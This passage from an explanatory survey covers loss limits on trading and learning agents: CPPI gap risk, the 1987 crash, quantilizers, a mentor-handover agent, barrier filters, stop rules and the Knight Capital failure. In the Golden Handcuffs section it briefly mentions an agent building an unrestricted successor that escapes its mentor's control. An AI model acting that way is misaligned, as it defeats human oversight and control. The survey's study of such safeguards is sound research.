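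In real markets, prices can fall by more than 1/m before the fund can trade, which pushes the fund below its floor. This is called gap risk. With m = 5 and a cushion of 20, the fund holds 100 in the risky asset, so a sudden fall of 25% loses 25 and leaves the fund 5 below its floor. Balder, Brandl and Mahayni (2005), in *Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading*, attribute gap risk to price jumps and illiquid markets, and model both by letting the fund trade only at set times.

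Cont and Tankov keep continuous trading but add jumps to the price. If jumps arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of breaking the floor within T years is

1 − exp(−Tλ*),

where λ* is the average number of downward jumps per year that are at least as large as 1/m. They fitted a model with exponentially distributed jumps to ten years of daily share prices up to December 2006. Their formula and estimates give these probabilities of a breach over five years:

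| Multiplier m | Fall that uses up the cushion | Without jumps | Microsoft | General Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0 | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
| 4 | 25% | 0 | 0.24% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 20% | 0 | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 17% | 0 | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0 | 58% | 30% |

Cont and Tankov suggest choosing the multiplier from an acceptable probability of loss. For a 5% chance of loss over five years, they read a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors from their graph, although their printed estimates imply about 5.3 for Microsoft. This turns the hard floor into an explicit chance constraint. The figures for small multipliers depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, because ten years of daily prices contain few, if any, falls large enough to breach the floor at those multipliers.

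Good performance can increase the loss from a breach. The two shares had similar breach probabilities over three years, but the expected loss given a breach was much larger for the Microsoft fund, and at m = 5 it was almost as large as the initial investment. Microsoft had the higher average return, about 30% a year, so the fund's cushion and position had usually grown a lot before the crash.

### Why higher volatility does not repair the model

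If prices move continuously and the fund trades continuously, the breach probability is zero at any volatility, because prices pass through every level on the way down and the fund can sell at each one. Assuming a higher volatility as a precaution therefore does not change the breach probability in this model.

With daily trading, the probability is no longer zero, but it is still far too low. Cont and Tankov's estimates for Microsoft imply a total volatility of about 39% a year, including jumps. If daily returns were normally distributed with this volatility, a 20% fall in one day would be nine standard deviations from the average. The probability of such a fall within five years would be less than one in a quadrillion, compared with 2.8% in the jump model.

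The designer could match the jump model's 2.8% breach probability by raising the assumed volatility to about 87%. That would badly misrepresent ordinary days, and the match would hold only at a multiplier of 5. At a multiplier of 4, the same volatility gives a breach probability of about 0.01%, while the jump model gives 0.24%. A single volatility figure can't correct this because the two models differ in how quickly falls become rarer as they get larger.

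Other remedies allow for breaches and assign the resulting losses to another party. Paulot and Lacroze (2009), in *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators*, explain that the issuer of a CPPI product often keeps the gap risk so that the investor receives the guaranteed sum. The issuer has in effect sold an option and has to price it. Some managers have passed the risk on through "crash notes", which pay their holders extra interest unless the portfolio suddenly drops by more than, say, 5%. In both cases, the investor's protection against a gap depends on the party that promised to cover it.

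Another approach is to set the tolerance from the start. *Value-at-Risk-Based Portfolio Insurance* (Alipour and Foroush Bastani, 2023) studies a strategy that sizes the risky position so that wealth has a chosen probability of ending the period below its floor. For example, if shares have a 5% chance of losing at least a quarter of their value, an investor with 100 and a floor of 80 can hold 80 in shares at a 5% tolerance. In simulated markets that switched between calm and volatile periods, ordinary CPPI had the better trade-off between risk and return in most cases. Those markets had no jumps, so the result is weak evidence about how the strategies compare in a sudden crash.

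The fund's outcome also depends on what it does after a breach. Colaneri, Mancinelli and Oliva (2024), in *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance*, simulated CPPI on the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2013 with a multiplier of 10. The fund fell through its floor in the 2008 crash and moved entirely into the safe asset, so it missed the recovery that began in early 2009 and could not pay the guaranteed sum. They propose a strategy that keeps some exposure to shares even after a breach, so the fund can recover but can also lose more.

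### October 1987

Many institutions used portfolio insurance in the autumn of 1987. Jessen, in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance* (CPPI), explains that the version common then used option theory to imitate a portfolio with a built-in floor, whereas CPPI needs no option theory. Both call for selling shares as prices fall.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) investigated the 1987 crash for the US government. The Dow Jones index fell by 31% between the close on 13 October and the close on 19 October, including 22.6% on the last day. An investor with more than 60 years of earlier data, going back to the early 1920s, would have seen no one-day fall larger than the 12.8% of October 1929. If the investor had treated that as the worst possible day, a peak of 100 and a 20% drawdown limit would have allowed a position of 156. A fall of 22.6% would have cost 35 and left the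 investor with 65, far below the floor of 80.

Selling during the day would have reduced this loss only if someone had been willing to buy at prices close to those in the model. The rule itself made that less likely. Consider a CPPI fund with m = 5 and a cushion of 20, which holds 100 in shares. If the price falls by 1%, the holding is worth 99 and the cushion is 19, so the rule requires a holding of 95 and the fund sells 4. One fund can do this without moving the market. Suppose, though, that such funds own 5% of all shares, and that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2%:

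1. A 1% fall makes the funds sell 4% of their shares, or 0.2% of the market.
2. Their selling lowers prices by another 0.4%.
3. That fall triggers more selling, which lowers prices by a further 0.16%, and so on.
4. The total fall is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%.

To a first approximation, a 10% shock becomes a 16.7% fall. If the funds own 7.5% of the market, the same shock becomes a 25% fall, which breaks the floor of every fund with a multiplier of 5. None of the funds would find this effect in price data from before the rule became popular.

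The task force described a similar sequence. A large trade deficit, rising interest rates and a proposed tax law started the decline, which set off automatic selling by portfolio insurers and by a few mutual funds whose investors were withdrawing money. Other institutions expected the insurers to sell more and sold ahead of them, which set off more automatic selling. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in index futures, contracts whose value follows the share index. Traders who normally keep the two markets in line passed the selling pressure from futures to shares until after midday, when the exchange's automated order system stopped being useful to them.

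Only about 3% of all shares changed hands during the decline, yet shares lost about $1 trillion in value. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". The market could handle selling by a few investors, which encouraged many to adopt strategies that needed far more buyers than the market had.

Portfolio insurance was not the only cause of the 1987 stock market crash. GAO's *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that economic, political, psychological and trading factors together caused it. But the episode shows that widespread use of a loss limit can widen the range of possible losses that the limit depends on. A trading agent faces the same problem if its designer estimates the worst price fall from data recorded before thousands of copies of the agent began to trade.

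### Harm that the cost does not record

In the cases so far, the designer measured the right kind of loss but misjudged how large it could be. A designer can also leave a kind of harm out of the cost function entirely.

Suppose the ten-step agent gets a third action, which earns 3 like a fast step and never causes a recorded loss, but always does 20 units of damage to someone else's property. Under any cost limit that rules out fast steps, the agent now takes the third action all ten times. It earns 30 and does 200 units of damage, but its recorded loss is zero, so it meets the expected-cost, chance and CVaR limits as well as the hard bound. Lowering the cap to zero, widening the support of the recorded losses or estimating their probabilities better would not change this.

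More data helps with the first error but not the second, because the cost record shows unexpectedly large losses but not damage that the cost model leaves out, however large. InferenceGuard has this second weakness, since a harmful response that its cost model misses doesn't count against the budget. The portfolio insurers' limits had it too, because they covered the clients' own wealth and ignored the effect of the selling on everyone else's.

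### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015, in a paper for a 2016 workshop, as a way to limit harm that nobody has specified. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarised it in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective does not include avoiding a crash. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will cause a crash if that makes the most money. A quantilizer stays closer to behaviour that people already trust.

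The designer chooses a baseline, a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each action in the same position. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. With q = 10%, it chooses from the best tenth of what the human might do.

Its guarantee applies to any cost function that is never negative, including one that nobody has written down:

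average cost under the quantilizer ≤ average cost under the baseline / q.

The quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline, so no action can contribute more than 1/q times as much to the average cost as it does under the baseline. The dual form of CVaR uses the same limit on probabilities, so the quantilizer's average cost is also at most the baseline's CVaR over the worst fraction q of actions. The quantilizer only takes actions in the baseline's support, so it also satisfies any hard bound that the baseline satisfies.

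Suppose one in every thousand plans a human might choose causes 10,000 units of unrecorded harm, and the others cause none. The table shows the worst case, in which the harmful plan also scores highest.

| Agent | Chance of the harmful plan | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the human (q = 1) | 0.1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1% | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Always takes the best plan | 100% | 10,000 |

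A smaller q gives a quantilizer a higher expected utility but a weaker guarantee. No other agent with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost function, including one that assigns a cost to only one action, so an agent can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does. Within that limit, an agent maximizes expected utility by giving the top actions as much probability as it can, which makes it a quantilizer.

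The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. A harmful sequence of ten actions can become (1/q)¹⁰ times as likely as under the baseline, which is ten billion times when q is 10%. If the agent quantilizes the whole ten-step plan instead, the factor is 10. Quantilizing each step separately is acceptable if the total harm is the sum of independent harms from each action. But some harms come only from a combination of actions, as when a long series of small, ordinary trades adds up to market manipulation.

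The guarantee also depends on the baseline. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of a human's usual actions do 1,000 units of unrecorded good and half do 1,000 units of unrecorded harm, so the human does no net harm on average. If the top tenth of actions all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm every time. The guarantee permits this because its limit is ten times the baseline's average harm of 500, calculated without subtracting the good that offset that harm.

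### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that learns from experience but always considers it possible that something new will lead to a huge loss. When it judges such a loss too likely, it hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or AI policy.

The agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. An agent that has learned to expect rewards close to 1 has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. At each step it works as follows:

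1. It calculates V, the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve under its current beliefs. V is a discounted average, so it lies between −L and 1.
2. If V is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
3. Otherwise, with a probability that shrinks over time, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer period, so that the agent can learn from it.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action that maximises expected reward.

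If the agent assigns probability p to every reward from now on being −L, then V is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. Under the second rule, a mentor therefore takes over whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1), which is about 0.2% for L = 1,000. The rule is in effect a chance constraint on the agent's beliefs, and the designer sets its tolerance by choosing L.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem ensures that p is high enough in new situations. They measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history and halts at exactly the present moment. One such program is "Stop when the agent first opens the reactor valve." Any such program can be turned into a model of the world in which everything has gone normally so far and every reward from now on is −L. The model fits all past data, so the agent can't rule it out, and a shorter program gives the model more weight. If the total weight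 of such models exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/(L + 1), a mentor acts.

A corollary applies this to particular events. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event, such as a certain kind of catastrophic action. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes that event before a mentor has. The designer can set L large enough for events of a given complexity without knowing what the events are. But each extra bit of K doubles the required L, which the designer can't calculate without a value for C. The protection also fades as an event recurs, because each repetition is less new.

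Two further theorems concern usefulness. The expected number of steps on which the second rule calls a mentor is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true environment. This number doesn't grow with the length of the run. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, it is about 7 million. The capability theorem shows that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps.

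"Eventually" can mean a very long time. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's schedule puts mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about 4% of the time around step one trillion. The bound on the agent's shortfall also has a term that grows with the cube of L. For L = 1,000, the bound puts no useful limit on the shortfall during the first 8 quadrillion steps. A real agent might learn much faster than these bounds guarantee, but Ebtekar and Cohen have not run experiments, and their agent can't run on any computer because calculating V involves all possible programs. They hope neural networks can approximate it.

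The results assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment and that true rewards are never negative. The first assumption is much weaker than knowing the largest possible loss, since the prior covers every environment that a program can describe. To rule out catastrophes, the designer must also assume that the mentors would never cause one, even when they take over in a situation created by another policy. A mentor must therefore always know a safe action, though it doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

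As with a wider support, the drawback is inaction, because the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If success requires a simple event that no mentor can bring about, such as a result beyond human ability, the agent's own policy won't be the first to achieve it. Bolder mentors would help, but someone would have to show that they are safe. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the new one.

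## Where a loss limit is enforced

In Ebtekar and Cohen's work, a mentor takes control when the learned policy may be unsafe. Simpler systems use a filter that changes dangerous actions or a switch that stops the agent. Either can enforce a loss limit even if the policy never learned to stay within it.

### Three places for a limit

A designer can enforce a loss limit in three places. The training objective can include the limit as a penalty or constraint. A filter between the policy and the world can replace unsafe actions with safe ones. A separate system can measure losses and stop the agent when they reach a threshold.

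Suppose training has gone wrong in the ten-step example, and the agent tries to go fast on every step despite a cap of 100. If the cap exists only in the training objective, the agent can lose 1,000. A filter that accounts for the possible loss of 100 on a fast step lets the agent go fast until its first loss and then substitutes slow steps. The agent never loses more than 100 and earns 29.1 on average. Shutting the agent down once it has lost 100 gives the same worst loss, but the average reward is slightly lower, at 28.7, because the agent earns nothing after the shutdown.

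With a cap of 50, the filter blocks every fast step. The stop system can't enforce this cap because it acts only after a loss, and the first loss is already 100.

| Place | What the designer must know | If the learned policy is bad | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | the cost of actions in training, and a large enough penalty | nothing else limits the loss | the policy breaks the limit in situations that training did not cover |
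| Filter | what each action could cost, and a safe alternative | the filter still blocks actions it recognises as unsafe | the forecast is wrong, or no safe action is left |
| Stop system | the loss so far, and a safe way to stop | the agent runs until it reaches the threshold | the loss grows too fast, or the measurement is wrong |

Designers can combine a filter with a safety reward. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal among obstacles. Agents trained with only a filter did much worse when the researchers removed it, like some of the policies that Wagener and colleagues tested. Agents that also received a matching safety reward could still reach the goal without the filter. A filter on its own hides the consequences of unsafe proposals from the policy, so training does little to discourage them.

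### A drawdown filter step by step

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h that is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in safe ones. In the simplest continuous-time version, h may fall no faster than α times its current value, so it can approach zero but not become negative. If the agent acts in steps, h after the next step must be at least (1 − α) times its current value. *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (2025) notes that with discrete steps or random outcomes, designers may have to use a condition that holds only with high probability.

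Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such a filter to limit drawdown. Their agent, BRaG, first learns to imitate a blend of five trading strategies and then improves through reinforcement learning. The filter checks its trades every day. With wealth W, peak M and drawdown limit D, it works as follows:

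1. Calculate the barrier B = D − (1 − W/M), which is the drawdown still allowed.
2. For each stock, take the mean and standard deviation of the last 20 daily returns. The forecast return is the mean minus one standard deviation.
3. Use these returns to forecast tomorrow's portfolio value after the proposed trades and their costs.
4. Check that the forecast value of B is at least 0.9 times today's value. (This sets α to 0.1.)
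5. If it isn't, replace the proposed trades with the closest ones that pass.

Suppose the limit is 20%, wealth has fallen from a peak of 100 to 90, and the agent wants to hold all 90 in one fund. The fund's recent returns have a mean of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1.5%, and the forecast return is the mean minus one standard deviation, a fall of 1.45%. B, the gap between the drawdown and the limit, is 10% today and must be at least 9% in the forecast. Forecast wealth must therefore be at least 89, a loss of at most 1. Ignoring costs, the filter cuts the holding to 1/0.0145, or about 69.

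This is the cushion rule again. Below the peak, the largest holding is α/f times the cushion, where f is the forecast fall. Here the multiple is 6.9, and wealth stays above the floor unless the fund falls by more than f/α, or 14.5%, in a day. The small α provides a large safety margin, which matters because the forecast is only mildly pessimistic. If returns were normally distributed, about 16% of days would bring a larger fall than forecast.

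The margin shrinks after a quiet month. If the mean is 0.1% and the standard deviation is 0.5%, the forecast is a fall of 0.4% and the multiple rises to 25. An investor with wealth of 83 may then hold 75 in the fund, and a 5% fall in the fund takes wealth to about 79, below the floor of 80. If the mean is higher than the standard deviation, the forecast is a gain and the filter doesn't limit the holding.

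The filter can also leave the agent with no permitted action. Once wealth is below the floor, B is negative, and the condition requires the forecast drawdown to shrink. If every stock has a negative forecast and the agent can't sell short, even holding only cash fails the check.

The guarantee covers the forecast portfolio value, and extends to actual wealth only if the forecast is pessimistic enough. For a single asset, a designer who knows which returns are possible can replace the forecast with the worst of them and set α to 1, which turns the filter into Hsieh's exact test.

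### Tests on trading and hedging agents

Orra and colleagues trained BRaG on data up to 2023 and tested it from January 2024 to September 2025 on 30 stocks in each of four markets. They also tested it on the US stocks without the barrier.

| US stocks | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRaG without the barrier | 53.0% | 1.26 | 25.9% |
| BRaG with the barrier | 54.0% | 1.47 | 18.0% |

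The barrier reduced the maximum drawdown by almost a third without lowering the return. However, the agent was also trained with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering its trades. Buying and holding the same stocks had a smaller maximum drawdown, 15.9%, but returned only 30.6%.

BRaG's maximum drawdown was 11.4% in the UK, 15.2% in India and 28.4% in Taiwan. Orra and colleagues don't state the limit for these tests. They tried limits from 5% to 20% in a separate experiment on the US stocks, and the Taiwan drawdown exceeds all of them. Either the limit for Taiwan was looser or the filter failed to enforce it.

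In *Tail-Safe Hedging*, Zhang (2025) filters the trades of an agent that hedges a portfolio exposed to US share prices and their volatility. The filter limits positions, the speed of trading and the distance from a target hedge. Zhang proves that the filter keeps the portfolio in the safe set if every condition holds with a margin at least as large as the effect of the worst model error. The designer must still know the largest possible error, which is another assumption about support.

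If no trade meets all the conditions, Zhang's filter relaxes them by an amount called slack, which it penalises and records. Zhang reports no violations of the hard constraints on steps with zero slack, but this excludes the steps where the filter had to relax its conditions. Zhang describes those steps as rare. All the tests used simulated markets, so they can't show how large the model's errors would be in real ones.

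A filter can also run without having any effect. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter that relies on a learned model of how a system moves. It worked for a cart balancing a pole and a simulated quadrotor, but it never enforced the speed limit on two simulated robots, Walker and HalfCheetah. The lowest barrier value per episode should have been at least zero, but it stayed around −7.8 for Walker and −18.8 for HalfCheetah throughout training. The researchers concluded that the model's error margin was so large that the filter's conditions were trivially satisfied, so the filter changed nothing.

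### Guardian

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an action filter on Atari games. A learner proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the nearest one that a fixed rule permits. The learner also counts only permitted actions when it estimates the value of future states. The designer must supply the rule, and the convergence proof assumes that every state has at least one permitted action.

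In the submarine game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with Guardian and 4,156 with the best alternative, a classifier-based filter. Guardian also scored higher, at 3,062 against 2,760, while an agent without a filter scored 1,894. A complete rule enforced on every action would have prevented all violations, so this result is only evidence of fewer violations, which is much weaker than a hard bound.

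Accounting for the filter in the learner's value estimates seems to matter as much as the filter itself. In the game Qbert, the full method scored 17,464. It scored 13,867 without the Guardian filter, and 13,478 with the filter but with value estimates that did not account for it. The preprint still has two figures captioned "ready to fill", so these results should be treated with some caution.

### A stop rule that achieved little

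Where a loss limit is enforced matters especially for trading agents built on language models, because a designer can write the limit into the model's instructions. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) cites evidence that such instructions are unreliable and puts the checks for its prediction-market agent in ordinary code instead. The code caps the size of each trade, the total exposure and the exposure to any single event. It also closes positions that have lost too much and blocks new ones when the portfolio's drawdown passes a threshold.

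This separation is far from universal. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that none of the academic trading schemes it reviewed described such limits outside the language model. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a survey of options-trading agents, includes one agent with a very strict separation. Code rejects unsuitable trades before the model sees them, and the model can only decline trades that have passed, so even a badly misled model can't place a trade that the code has rejected.

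One test of a stop rule had a disappointing result. *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) combines a reinforcement learning agent with a language model that reads financial news. Benhenda (2025) introduced an earlier agent of this kind in *FinRL-DeepSeek*. The newer design makes three changes to force the agent to act on the language model's warnings: it discards unreliable warnings, penalises dangerous holdings during training, and adds a circuit breaker that sells the agent's assets.

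On NASDAQ data, these changes increased returns and reduced the maximum drawdown (the portfolio's largest fall from a peak) from 58.4% to 56.1%.

In the test, the three changes together did not prevent a very large loss. The test can't isolate the circuit breaker's effect because the reported comparison applies all three changes at once. Maximum drawdown also depends on a single episode in the price history, so a difference of 2.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

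A rule that sold everything at 20% below the peak and stayed out of the market would have kept the drawdown near 20%, unless prices jumped past the threshold. The 56% drawdown means that this breaker didn't enforce such a limit, not that stop rules in general are ineffective. A breaker that depends on news warnings can miss any fall that comes without one.

### Knight Capital

A loss limit outside the trading program also protects against faults in the program. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million after a software failure on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market.

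The router once had its own stop rule, a counter that ended the small orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function that relied on this counter in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August, new orders activated the old function on that server, and it kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded.

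In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, leaving Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions. The account that received these trades had a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately.

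Knight relied on people to notice the problem. Its monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged on busy days. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the faulty function there too.

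The fault arose after the decision to trade, so a better trading policy would not have helped. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but these checks couldn't catch orders that the router itself created. A limit has to be enforced at the last point before orders reach the market to cover everything upstream. Knight had automatic shutdowns for losses on some of one trading group's strategies, but none covered the router.

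### The market access rule

US law already required such a limit under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with market access to have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or look like errors or duplicates. The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so neither a customer nor the customer's trading program can loosen the limits. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

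The rule limits orders and exposure, but this does not cap losses, because a short position can lose more than its initial value.

The rule did not ensure that Knight had a working limit. Knight's staff listed its existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that they complied, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A more useful check would have simulated a runaway router and confirmed that something blocked its orders. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market, and it responded mainly by fixing that system. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule.

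### Choices a stop rule needs

The system that measures the loss should not depend on the program that the limit is meant to stop. Even an independent monitor can be wrong if the agent moves prices. In 37 stocks, Knight Capital accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%. A monitor that used the latest price would have recorded a profit on shares whose price Knight's own buying had pushed up. A position limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the position appears profitable.

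How often the monitor should measure losses depends on how fast the agent can lose money. Suppose the agent can lose $1 million a minute, the monitor checks every five minutes, and stopping takes another minute. The loss can then exceed the trigger by $6 million, so a limit of $20 million requires a trigger of $14 million. The trigger must be lower still to allow for sudden price jumps. For very fast trading, *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends stopping the agent with simple code, because language models are too slow, and having a language model explain the cause later.

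A tight threshold also causes frequent stops. *Agentic Trading* gives the example of a halt at 5% below the peak. If a portfolio has a daily volatility of 1% and no average gain, and is monitored continuously, a drawdown of this size takes an average of (5/1)², or 25, trading days to occur. A 20% drawdown would take an average of 400. Each stop costs the agent whatever it would have earned before restarting.

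An agent that stops trading at its loss limit but keeps its positions can continue to lose money. Selling the positions ends that risk, but it makes the loss permanent and can push prices down further. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* therefore recommends that when several agents trade the same stock, an agent that breaches its limit should stop trading but keep its position, to avoid a selling spiral like the one in 1987. Halting is also risky for a hedging agent, because it leaves the portfolio exposed as prices move. If Zhang's filter fails to find a solution, the system switches to a simpler hedging method instead of halting.

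Someone must also decide when a stopped agent may restart and whether its old losses still count. If a rule stops an agent at a 20% drawdown but each restart treats current wealth as a new peak, four stops can leave the agent with 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its original wealth. That is a total drawdown of 59%, although every run stayed within its limit. To preserve the original limit, the system has to keep the old peak and prevent the agent from resetting it.

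Whoever authorises a restart also needs to know why the agent stopped. Zhang assigns this investigation in advance, through procedures that Knight lacked. If the filter has to relax a hard constraint, risk and compliance staff partly freeze trading and investigate the cause within a day. If the solver fails, operations staff and model-risk managers have four hours to find the cause.
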